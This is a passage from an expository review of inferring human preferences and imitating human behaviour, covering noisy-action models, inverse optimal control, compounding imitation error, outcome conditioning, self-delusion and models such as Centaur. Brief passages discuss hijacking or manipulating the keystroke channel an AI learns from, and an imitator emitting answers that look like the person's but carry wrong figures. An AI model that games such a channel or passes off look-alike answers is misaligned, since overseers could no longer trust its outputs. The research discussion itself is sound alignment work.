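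| Assumed slip rate | How much more she values A than B (β = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2 |
| 5% | 2.8 |
| 9% | 4.4 |
| 10% | No upper limit |

All four rows predict the same log, so estimating the slip rate requires other evidence. One could ask her to copy a printed page, so that the intended keys are known, and assume that she slips as often when writing her own sentences. One could also move B to the far side of the keyboard, where she would no longer hit it by accident but would still press it if she liked it.

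### Where movements vary

A fixed slip rate leaves out how human movement noise depends on the strength of the motor command. The standard deviation of a movement's result is roughly proportional to the size of the command. A fast reach takes more force than a slow one, so it lands less accurately. Her slip rate is therefore partly her own choice, and she can slow down if B deletes her work.

People also leave some errors alone. When the researcher presses the space bar, her thumb can land anywhere along its length but must not land above or below it. Correcting a drift along the bar would take effort, and the correction would be another command with noise of its own, so it isn't worth making. Over thousands of presses we should expect the landing points to spread out along the bar and stay close together across it. Researchers who study movement call this the *minimum intervention principle*.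 It makes noise informative, because the errors a person bothers to correct are the ones that matter to her. (A Boltzmann model also predicts more variation where less is at stake, but not that the variation grows with force.)

*Inverse optimal control* makes use of this structure. It is a close relative of IRL that infers what costs a person is trying to keep low, and often other things about her, from how she moves. Straub, Schultheis and colleagues, in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty*, developed a version for observers who see only the movement and have no record of the motor commands. In their reaching task, a person controls the turning forces at two joints of an arm and tries to minimise

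J = (final distance from target)² + c_v (final speed)² + c_a Σ (command)²

where c_v and c_a say how much she minds arriving fast and using force. The method estimates these two costs along with the noise in her movements and the noise in what she sees. It works as follows:

1. Pick trial values for the costs and the noise.
2. Work out how someone with those values would move if she planned nearly as well as possible, allowing for her own noise.
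3. Go through the recorded movement step by step. At each step, keep a range of guesses about where she believes her arm to be, and use them to predict its next position.
4. Adjust the trial values until the recorded positions are as probable as possible.

The quantities can be told apart because a higher penalty on force makes reaching the target relatively less important to her, while more motor noise makes her reaches more variable.

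Straub and colleagues tested this on four tasks. For each task, they simulated 100 people with different costs and noise levels, each making 50 movements. They compared the method with one based on causal entropy maximisation, which has no model of what the person can see. An error of 0.11 means a typical estimate was 11% away from the true value.

| Task | Median error, new method | Median error, older approach |
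|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Walking to a target | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.41 | 3.82 |

The older approach estimated the noise badly even when given the true motor commands. But the simulated people moved just as the new method assumes, so the results show only whether the quantities can be recovered in principle, not how well the method describes real arm movements.

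Another of their simulations is closer to the problem of inferring preferences. A person has to reach a target in a room with one light. She can judge her position perfectly beside the light, but 5 metres from it her estimate has a standard deviation of 1 metre. She therefore first walks away from the target, to the light, to find out where she is. The older approach inferred that she liked being in that part of the room. The new method correctly attributed the detour to her poor eyesight in the dark and found almost no liking for the light. A robot that made the older mistake might keep her beside the light, although she only needed to be told where she was.

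Researchers have to give the method the general form of the person's noise and of the physics. The method approximates her beliefs with a bell curve, which fails if she thinks the target is in one of two separate places. Straub and colleagues also expect it to work less well with many unknown quantities, partly because different combinations of values will then fit the same movements. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) applies the same approach to experiments in which people follow a moving target with a mouse. Its model adds the possibility that a person misunderstands how the target moves.

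### Rational under the wrong model

One method for studying animals is based on that possibility. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) treats an animal that seems to behave badly as acting optimally on false assumptions about its surroundings, and infers both the assumptions and the rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to smooth movement.

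They used a task called "catching fireflies", which neuroscientists already run with animals in virtual reality. A firefly blinks once on a dark plain and disappears. The player earns a reward by steering to the spot and stopping close enough to it. The texture of the ground shows her roughly how fast she is moving but provides no landmarks, so she has to keep track of her position by adding up her speed over time. A player who believes she moves more slowly than she does will overshoot, even if she wants the reward and plans perfectly.

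Kwon and colleagues first trained a pair of neural networks to play the game well under any combination of beliefs and rewards, which the networks receive as an input. Each combination defines a player who acts rationally given her beliefs and rewards. The method then searches for the combination under which the recorded actions are most probable. Nobody can record what a player perceived, so the method averages over 50 samples of what she might have seen.

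With 500 recorded firefly trials, each lasting about 5 to 15 steps, the estimates closely matched the true beliefs and rewards. The player was again a simulation, which Kwon and colleagues chose because nobody knows a real animal's true beliefs. They did not compare their method with another because none existed for continuous movement.

Reddy and colleagues found that inferring beliefs and rewards together did much worse than inferring them separately. It worked for Kwon and colleagues because they narrowed the possibilities much further. Their players differ only in a handful of physical quantities and all plan perfectly. If a real animal planned badly, no player would match it, and the method would return the closest one, describing a failure of planning as a false belief. The method therefore infers what an animal believes by assuming that the animal is rational, which is another normative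 assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

### Joint angles, keystrokes and sentences

Someone has to decide what counts as an action before any of these methods can start. A machine watching the researcher type could record the angles of her finger joints, the keys she presses or the sentences she finishes. If it records joint angles, typing a 2 is a long series of numbers that she never repeats exactly, and a slip is a small deviation in those numbers. If it records keystrokes, the same slip is one wrong symbol. If it records whole sentences, a reader may hardly notice the slip, but there are far more possible sentences than she could have considered.

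The choice of what counts as an action also changes what a machine infers when movements aren't noisy. The researcher checks 73% of her drafts, from which a Boltzmann model with β = 1 infers that checking is worth 1 more than sending at once. Suppose the machine's designers list two equally good ways of checking, with the mouse and with the keyboard. The model then gives checking a higher probability for the same values, so it infers from the same 73% that checking is worth only about 0.3 more, even though her preferences haven't changed.

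Keystrokes are attractive for alignment because they are easy to identify as actions. In the exchange described earlier, Byrnes imagined a robot that watches someone cook. If the robot has learned about the world on its own, its model may consist of a huge number of unlabelled patterns, with nothing to mark which ones are the person's deliberate acts. Someone would have to find those acts in the model, and Byrnes saw no straightforward way to do so reliably. Kosoy suggested giving human actions a specific channel into the system, and Byrnes took a keyboard as an example. Each keystroke arrives through its own input and counts as a deliberate act by definition, so ordinary supervised learning can produce a model of what the person would type next. Byrnes was still unsure how to get from that model to what the person wants.

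The definition is convenient, but the wrong key shows that it is not always true. It helps if the channel records deletions, because a log with 0.3, a backspace and 0.2 shows a slip that the researcher noticed, which the finished answer would hide. Other evidence never enters the channel. She might groan at a result, work something out on paper or phone her colleague, and a machine that receives only keystrokes would treat the resulting pause like any other.

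A channel can also be hijacked. If someone else types at her keyboard, or a program generates keystrokes, the machine will attribute them to her. Kosoy raised this danger and added that even a perfect way of pointing at a person's brain wouldn't remove it, because someone could manipulate the person. Kosoy tentatively suggested keeping the AI away from situations in which the channel no longer carries what its designers intended, perhaps by having it stay close to what a person would do, which makes the channel's safety depend on how well the AI imitates a person.

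### When the copy runs alone

Small errors can add up when a copy has to continue from its own output. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a task and ε the average probability that the copy acts differently from the expert in the situations the expert reaches. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

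cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

The copy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps. After that, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training doesn't help, and it could incur the maximum loss at every remaining step. With 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound allows an extra loss of 10, compared with 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step.

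The bound is a worst case, but growth with the square of T does occur. Suppose a machine has to type ABABAB and so on, choosing each letter based on the one before. In training, the letter before is always right, and the machine errs once in 1,000 times. When it types 100 letters on its own, one error makes every later letter wrong until it errs again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula, taken from earlier work by Kääriäinen, by which the machine will get about 4.7 letters wrong on average.

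Their own remedy, DAgger, is to ask the expert for help in the situations the copy gets itself into:

1. Train a copy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the copy act, and record every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each one.
4. Add her answers to the data, train a new copy on all of it, and repeat.

If the final copy differs from her with probability ε in the situations that the copy itself reaches, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can always recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. With u = 3, the extra cost in the earlier example falls from 10 to 0.3. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as large as T, and asking her doesn't improve the guarantee. For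 the researcher, u is small while she can still delete a bad sentence, but may be large once she has sent it. The guarantee for DAgger also requires roughly T rounds of training and a set of candidate policies that includes one that can answer as she does.

The expert also has to be available. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. It adds that even a perfect copy of the expert can drift into unfamiliar situations if the world differs from the one in the demonstrations, for example because of wind. The researcher may also have to think for another ten minutes to say what she would type after a paragraph she would never have written, and her answer will again leave out the thinking.

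### Smooth actions

Foster and colleagues' result, that a task's length need not matter if the learner trains on the logarithmic loss, applies well to keys and words, but it doesn't show that such corrections are unnecessary when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the result, like the T² bound, depends on the copy often taking exactly the expert's action. A copy can press the same key as the expert, but it will practically never turn a steering wheel to exactly the same angle, however much data it has. Its error rate by this measure is therefore 100% even when every angle is nearly right.

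They proved that nearly right is sometimes not good enough. Their main result assumes that:

- the expert always does the same thing in the same state, and her action changes smoothly as the state changes;
- the world is also smooth and free of chance, and it is stable, meaning that the effects of a small disturbance die away exponentially whether or not the expert is in control;
- the learner has only the demonstrations, doesn't know how the world responds to actions, and can neither practise nor ask questions;
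- the copy's action depends smoothly on the current state alone, apart from random noise of the same kind in every state.

Under these conditions, in some tasks the copy's error in action is at least proportional to 1.05^H times the error achievable on the expert's own data, where H is the number of steps. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The growth stops at a ceiling, which is lower if the copy is allowed to be less smooth. Inferring a reward function first or knowing the true costs doesn't help, because the theorem restricts the copy itself, not how the learner arrived at it.

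Two cars can illustrate the proof. They steer differently, and each has a driver whose steering suits it. Either car would straighten out if nobody touched the wheel. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which car it will get, and if it closely copies the driver of one car but gets the other, each correction makes the car swerve a little more. Letting go of the wheel would be safe in both cars, but it wouldn't imitate either driver. In a simulation of a similar system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that applying no control eventually did better than every policy they had trained.

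The theorem proves that such tasks exist, not that most tasks are like this, and dropping one of its conditions can help a great deal. If the learner knows how the world responds, it can in principle restrict itself to copies that keep the system stable. Plain behaviour cloning works if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path. In an unstable world, however, errors can grow exponentially and cause every kind of copy that learns from demonstrations alone to fail.

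Robot designers often drop the last condition by using *action chunking*, in which the copy commits to several actions at a time. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) describes a setting in which the error of a step-by-step copy can grow as 2^H over H steps. If the copy instead commits to k actions at a time and is fitted to the expert over all of them, its error grows at most in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k). For 16 steps and chunks of eight, the two figures are 65,536 and 81. A copy that chooses one action at a time but uses only an earlier state gains just as much, so the benefit seems to come from reacting less to the latest state, which contains the copy's latest errors. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also supports the remedy of wider demonstrations, since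 data from an expert alone show only that a copy matches her close to her own path.

Designers can also change the action set by dividing a continuous range, such as steering angles, into a limited number of steps. This introduces a rounding error that more data doesn't remove, and Simchowitz and colleagues warn that it can grow exponentially. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, prove that the error grows only polynomially if the world is stable and the expert's probabilities for the rounded actions change gradually with the state. A perfectly precise expert fails the strictest form of the second condition, because a tiny change in the state can switch her from one rounded action to the next. The probabilities would change gradually for someone whose hand shakes a little, so motor noise may make a person easier to copy safely, even though it makes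 their preferences harder to infer.

More data also fails to help when the imitator cannot perceive what the expert perceives. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained imitators that saw less than the experts they copied, and found that the errors of behaviour cloning grew strongly with the length of the task, while those of DAgger grew less. Foster and colleagues had found hardly any such growth in similar tasks where the imitator could represent the expert's policy. The comparison suggests that compounding error comes mainly from the imitator's inability to match the expert, rather than from too few demonstrations. A machine that learns from the researcher's keystrokes has this problem whenever her next sentence depends on something she worked out in her head. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that such a learner will inevitably make some mistakes and has to act in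 the world to find out which of them are serious.

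## Outcomes that never occurred in the data

A machine trained on the researcher's log has to answer her colleague's question about an experiment that nobody has run. How much the log helps depends on what is new about the experiment. The joint distribution over actions and outcomes combines her policy, π(a | s), with the world's response, P(o | s, a), and for each kind of novelty, the log lacks different information about these two distributions.

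| What is new | Example | What the log shows of her policy | What the log shows of the world's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | A question on a subject she has never written about | Only what she does in similar situations | Only what happens in similar situations |
| Action | Publishing a draft instead of sending it to her colleague | A frequency of zero | Nothing |
| Outcome | A fire in an experiment she recommended | Everything she usually does | A frequency of zero after every action |

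If a person never takes an action in the data, she may just not have thought of it, like a shopper who overlooks a dull packet of peanuts. Outcomes that never occurred make no difference to a model that only copies her in familiar situations. It can imitate her perfectly without containing any information about what starts fires. That missing information matters once somebody uses the model to choose actions for their results.

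### The action behind an unseen result

Suppose the colleague wants a discovery, o, of a kind that none of the researcher's answers has ever led to. One way to use the learned distribution is to ask what she probably did, given that the discovery followed:

P(a | s, o) = π(a | s) P(o | s, a) / Σ π(a′ | s) P(o | s, a′)

If o has never occurred, its recorded frequency is zero after every action, and the formula gives 0/0. A longer log in which o still never occurs can only show that o is rare. For example, after 3,000 checked drafts and no discovery, the chance per draft is probably below 0.1%. But the formula depends on the ratio of o's probabilities after different actions, which could be anything even if both probabilities are tiny.

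Statisticians often remove zeros by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each count. If the researcher has checked 900 drafts and sent 100 unchecked, this puts the chance of a discovery at 1 in 902 after checking and 1 in 102 without checking. The formula then gives almost exactly even odds that she checked the draft behind the first discovery. This answer uses no knowledge of drafts or discoveries, because the rule simply assigns a higher chance of discovery to whichever option she has tried less often.

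A better answer needs a world model, which can assign a probability to an unseen event by treating it as a combination of familiar parts. For example, an engineer can estimate the load at which a new bridge would collapse without waiting for it to collapse. However, many world models will fit the same log and give different probabilities for o, so the machine also needs an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. Until o occurs, we can't tell from the log whether the bias was a good one.

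### Copying people who got lucky

Conditioning on a result can mislead even when every probability is correct. Suppose people who want a certain result take a gamble 10% of the time and follow a careful plan 0.1% of the time, and nothing else they do produces that result.

| | Gamble | Careful plan |
|---|---|---|
| How often people choose it | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that it produces the result | 1% | 50% |
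| How often people choose it and get the result | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Share of all cases in which the result occurs | Two-thirds | One-third |

A machine that assumes the result will occur, and does what people did when it did, will gamble two times in three. It succeeds with probability 2/3 × 1% + 1/3 × 50%, or about 17%. This is far better than the 0.15% that people manage, but following the plan every time would succeed 50% of the time. Most people who got the result did gamble, so the inference is correct about the past, but a new gamble still has only a 1% chance of success.

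Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that this procedure never lowers the success rate if the machine carries it out exactly. For a single decision, the proportional gain is

gain = variance of Q / (average of Q)²

where Q is the chance of success after each action, and the variance and average run over the actions people take. In the example this comes to about 115, which matches the rise from 0.15% to 17%. When people's actions all succeed about equally often, the gain almost vanishes. With two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and people choosing each half the time, conditioning raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

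The procedure also does little for good actions that people rarely take. If people followed the careful plan one time in a million, conditioning on success would make the machine choose it only 0.05% of the time, and the machine would succeed about 1% of the time. Repeating the procedure helps. In the original example, a machine that records its own attempts and conditions on success again chooses the plan 96% of the time and succeeds 48% of the time. But each repetition requires trying the actions in the world or in a reliable simulation, and if nobody has ever obtained the result, the first round contains no successes to copy.

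### Asking for a high reward

Some machine learning systems are designed to work this way. The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, learns to predict the next action in a recorded attempt from the situation and the total reward the attempt went on to earn. A user then enters a high reward and carries out the action it predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that such systems can fail when outcomes depend partly on chance, however much data they have. In their simplest example, the data contain three actions in equal numbers. One always gives a reward of 1. Another is a gamble that gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The third never gives exactly 1. The gamble accounts for a third of the attempts that received 1, so a system asked for a reward of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17.

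This is compatible with Russo's theorem. The system's chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 50% to 83%, but that measure of success doesn't account for how bad the failures are. Requesting an extremely high result can favour the most volatile options, as in Russo's example of a slot machine with 100 arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9, and the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. If success means exceeding a fairly high payout, conditioning on it favours the reliable arm. If the threshold is close to 1, the erratic arms exceed it more often, so conditioning on success lowers the average payout.

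Paster and colleagues prove that a system trained in this way can reliably deliver a result only if conditioning on that result leaves the world's responses unchanged. Conditioning on a reward of 1 changes those responses because it makes the gamble look as if it always wins. Their method, ESPER, groups recorded attempts by how the agent behaved and ignores how the world happened to respond. It labels each attempt with the average reward of its group, and the user asks for a high average. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable average, ESPER scored 1.0 in the gambling example, while ordinary conditioning scored about 0. ESPER raised the score from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes moved at random, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048.

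Averaging removes luck only when the records include failures as well as successes, and it can't be done for outcomes with no records. The guarantee in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) assumes that the world is nearly free of chance and that the requested reward occurs often enough in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if someone requests a reward far above any on record, the training doesn't constrain what the system does.

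### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

Another error arises when the person in the recordings knew something that the recordings leave out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A sequence model, a program that predicts what comes next in a series, learns from recordings of which box she opened and what she found.

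The model predicts well when she is the one choosing. It gives each box a probability of 50% before she chooses, and predicts a prize with certainty afterwards. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, although it will find a frog half the time. It treats its own random choice as if it had been made by someone who knew which box held the prize. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

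Write θ for what the expert knew, here the location of the prize. The two calculations that the model should keep apart are

P(o | a) = Σ P(θ | a) P(o | θ, a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The first is for watching the expert, whose choice is evidence about θ. The second is for the model's own choices, and do(a) means that the action came from outside the process that produced the recordings. In the example, the probability of a prize is 1 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The remedy is to use the second for all the model's own actions, so that it learns from their effects and never from having taken them.

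Ortega and colleagues tested both calculations on a slot machine with several arms, after modelling an expert who knew which arm was best. They ran each version three times for 20 rounds. The version that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. The corrected version tried more arms at the start and, in all three runs, ended up pulling mostly the best one.

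A machine that learns from the researcher's log can make the same mistake. When she types that a figure is 0.2, she has spent ten minutes working it out, so she defends it confidently in her next sentences. The machine might type 0.2 because she would have typed it a third of the time. If it then continues as she would, it will confidently defend a guess. Even a machine that predicts her perfectly can make this mistake, so it differs from the compounding error of an inaccurate copy.

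A designer can train a model to avoid self-delusion if the expert is available. As in DAgger, the model continues from its own actions while the expert shows what she would have done, but here the purpose is to deal with her hidden knowledge rather than unfamiliar situations. This is much harder with recordings alone, because if the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from an expert who knew something different. Ortega and colleagues show that the problem would remain even if the data contained every possible sequence, so the designer has to assume something about what the expert might have known. The problem is mild where a few observations reveal the hidden facts.

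Conditioning on a goal can also produce self-delusion, because choosing a goal is an action too. A machine that assumes the new experiment will succeed will infer that nature works in a way that makes it succeed. It will then recommend whatever would be sensible if that were true, when the colleague wanted to know whether it is true.

### Preferences about things nobody has considered

Even if the machine avoids these errors and can estimate the chance of every result of the new experiment, it still has to learn how much the researcher would care about each one. She may never have thought about some of them.

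In easy cases, her preference follows from values she already has. She surely prefers that the experiment not blind anyone, even if she has never considered the possibility, because she already cares about people's eyesight. She may not yet have a preference about whether people should live for a thousand years. She would have to think about it, and her conclusion might depend on what she thought of first. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence that the order of survey questions changes the values people report makes this a real possibility. If two equally careful ways of thinking would lead her to opposite conclusions, the machine is uncertain because she has no preference yet, not because it lacks data, and asking her would partly create one.

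Whole futures contain too much for anyone to compare, so researchers show people short fragments of behaviour and ask which they prefer. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that the answers mix what a person wants with what she expects to happen next. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly. She prefers a fragment in which the robot moves to the left edge of a grid, because she wrongly believes that it will reappear on the right, near the treasure. A method that assumes her beliefs are correct will infer that she likes the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead give each fragment the score

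r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

where r is her reward for each step and V is what she expects to gain after the fragment ends, rightly or wrongly. Her mistake about the edge then appears in V and leaves r alone.

They prove that if r and V together reproduce all her preferences between fragments, then r ranks all possible futures as she does. The proof assumes that some reward function captures her preferences among whole futures, and that she prefers one fragment to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following the first to the one she imagines following the second. This is encouraging because it covers futures that nobody has shown her. But every such future is a new sequence of states from a fixed list, and the rewards of those states add up. r isn't defined for kinds of state that aren't on the list. The proof also assumes that she expects the effects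 of any fragment to wear off eventually, which leaves out permanent outcomes such as extinction.

Even a preference she already has may leave hardly any trace in what she does. Suppose a shortcut in the laboratory would save the researcher time worth 1 to her, but carries a tiny risk of an accident that has never happened. She takes it half the time. On the Boltzmann-rational model, the two options are then equally good to her, so the risk must cost her 1. This fits two very different people:

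| | If she thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 | If she thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| How bad the accident is to her | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost to her of a known risk of 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Would she accept that risk for a gain of 10? | Nearly always | Almost never |

The machine could distinguish these people by finding out what each would do if she knew the odds of the accident, but that situation never arises. Kosoy raised the same difficulty in general terms in the exchange with Byrnes described earlier. A mathematical definition of goal-directedness, Kosoy suggested, might let an AI infer a person's *utility function* (a numerical ranking of outcomes) from her policy. But Kosoy added that this might require knowing her counterfactual behaviour (what she would do in circumstances that don't occur), and that it was unclear whether natural assumptions could replace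 this knowledge. Even with that knowledge, the AI would need the assumptions about her planner that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary.

### Predicting people in new experiments

A machine could try to predict the missing behaviour, so it matters how well models of people work outside their training data. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) made the best-known such model, Centaur, by training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They tested it on new people in familiar experiments, then on experiments that differed more and more from the training data. The table converts their scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

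| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options, after training on two or more than three | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a subject absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | None available |

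Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. These are good results for new situations, but people in these studies choose from a list of options, usually for points or small sums of money, so the tests provide little evidence about outcomes unlike any in the data.

Critics doubted that Centaur uses the information people use. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) deleted the instructions from four experiments, or replaced them with an order to always choose option J. These changes should have made Centaur do badly, but it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Given only the list of earlier choices, it beat those models in two of the four experiments. A predictor that relies on patterns in the sequence of choices would fail on a new task that broke those patterns.

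Later evidence partly answers this criticism. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data and removed information from 27 experiments in stages. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When vague phrases such as "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they got, the models did worse than guessing. So the models use most of the information shown to participants, at least in experiments they were trained on.

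Running a model on its own choices is a harder test. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a game with two options, where the better option became the worse one halfway through. People switch after a few trials, but Centaur switched only weakly, and in some runs not at all. A model that mostly repeats the last choice can predict people's choices in such a game well, because it is wrong only around the switch, but when run on its own choices it will keep choosing the same option. In a sorting test that Centaur was not trained on, it made far more errors than people do, and a specialised model predicted people better. Binz and colleagues had reported more human-like results when they ran Centaur on its own choices in three experiments. Namazova and colleagues also tested one of these, but they measured how choices changed with the number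 of turns left, and found that Centaur did not reproduce the human pattern.

Science (2025) reported that critics had found Centaur recalling more digits than a person could and responding at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) attributes such behaviour to the model lacking the basic limits on human thought. A model can predict people in known conditions without these limits, but in a new condition a person's behaviour may depend on a limit that the earlier experiments never tested.

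The clearest evidence of how accuracy changes in new experiments comes from Oh and Gobet. On familiar experiments, eight comparable models performed almost equally, typically assigning probabilities of 58% to 60% to the choices people made. On 18 unseen experiments, the range was 36% to 45%. Larger models did better on the unseen experiments, but only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best ordinary language model not trained on the behavioural data. Oh and Gobet add that nobody has tested whether such models generalise to outcomes more extreme than those in the training data.

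In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), many of Centaur's developers examined a larger collection of experiments. Centaur predicted people's behaviour modestly better than its starting model did on tasks absent from its training. They also found that training a language model to be an assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and that this loss has grown in newer models. Developers who want to model human behaviour should therefore be wary of starting from a chatbot.

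They also tried adding facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores, but this made almost no difference to predictions of that person's choices. Past behaviour works better. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each do several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It beat both ordinary language models and a version of Centaur, and the improvement depended on having that person's own earlier choices. However, the gains over the best ordinary model were small except in tasks that involved learning which option gives the most reward. The main results also come from testing the model on new people, but on tasks it had already seen others do.

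### Predicting the effect of a new policy

*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) stresses that predicting new people under old conditions is a different test from predicting people under new rules or incentives. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, studied the second, harder test using two field trials of ways to increase COVID-19 vaccination. In the part of the Swedish trial they kept for testing, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Some models without data from the trial itself were wrong about the vaccination rate by as much as 75 points.

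Batistoni and colleagues then trained the models on a pilot sample, a fifth of the participants in each trial. The models then predicted vaccination rates accurately, but their predicted effects followed the pilot's errors. In the Swedish pilot, the payment seemed to raise vaccination by 1.6 points, and models trained only on the pilot predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points. In Ghana, a large cash payment wrongly seemed to discourage vaccination in the pilot. After accounting for noise in the trials, the trained models did about as well as a forecast of no effect, so the trials were too small to show that the models had learned anything about the effects.

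The Swedish models did learn which people were likely to get vaccinated, because the questionnaire had asked about attitudes to vaccines. A simple statistical formula using four of those questions did nearly as well. This is the gap Ortega and colleagues described, where a model can learn how people's characteristics relate to their choices but still fail to predict what happens when somebody intervenes. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports a compatible finding about opinions. Language models reproduced several overall patterns in how people change their beliefs, but estimating the size of an effect still required data from people.

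The models in the vaccination study are old, and newer ones may forecast better, but this is hard to establish. GPT-4o, given no data from the trial, put the effect of the Swedish payment at 4.2 points, which matches the published estimate. That estimate was published before GPT-4o was trained, so it may have been in the training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check for such overlap or test simulated participants on completely new scenarios. If nobody has tried a policy, there is no published estimate of its effect for a model to reproduce.

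## Proposals that act from a learned human distribution

An AI can also use a model of human behaviour to choose its own actions. Several proposals for safe AI start from a learned distribution of what a person might do, in the hope that a system kept within that range won't do anything much worse than the person would. In the simplest, the AI copies her. In others, it picks the best of the actions she might take, or hands control back to her when the model is unsure. How much protection these proposals give depends largely on how well the model estimates the probability of actions she rarely takes.

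### Copying people

In one version of plain imitation, which alignment researchers discussed online, a group of people live in a house with a computer that shows them text, pictures and videos, and they respond at the keyboard. A machine compares a large set of possible policies for the household, picks the one that the recorded keystrokes make most probable, and then stops learning. Many copies of this policy could run much faster than human thought, and could be used, for example, to prevent others from building dangerous AI.

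If the set includes the household's true policy, then with enough data the copy's probability for any event, however far in the future, is mathematically guaranteed to come within any chosen margin of the true one. The machine doesn't need to know the household's preferences or thoughts, only how those thoughts affect what they type. But the guarantee gives no figure for how much data is enough, and nobody can carry out the calculation for a realistic set of policies. Because the copy's probabilities are only accurate to within a margin, it may also give a probability of one in a thousand to something the household would never do.

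Critics in the discussion worried that a copy of a person would be harder to build than an AI with a goal of its own. A copy has to reproduce everything that affects the keystrokes, including typical errors and irrelevant memories, whereas a goal-directed AI can ignore whatever doesn't help it. Dangerous AI might therefore arrive before any copy good enough to guard against it. A defender replied that a copy has to model people only in the situations they meet, while a goal-directed AI must also work out how they would react to things it might do. The critics are clearly right about tasks such as chess, which requires no model of people. The difference in difficulty is probably smaller for an AI that has to outwit people.

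Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject several arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. An imitator can still fail by being less able than the person it copies. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a human who succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the human does. By many natural measures of similarity, its best imitation is to fail every time, because failing matches the human 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does.

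A better measure solves only part of this problem. Suppose the researcher sends a worked answer 95% of the time and otherwise writes that she is too busy. A program that can't do the work could match her words most often by always claiming to be busy. Training on the logarithmic loss would prevent this, because the program would have to give that reply its true probability of 5%. The rest of the time, it would still write something that looks like one of her answers but has mostly wrong figures.

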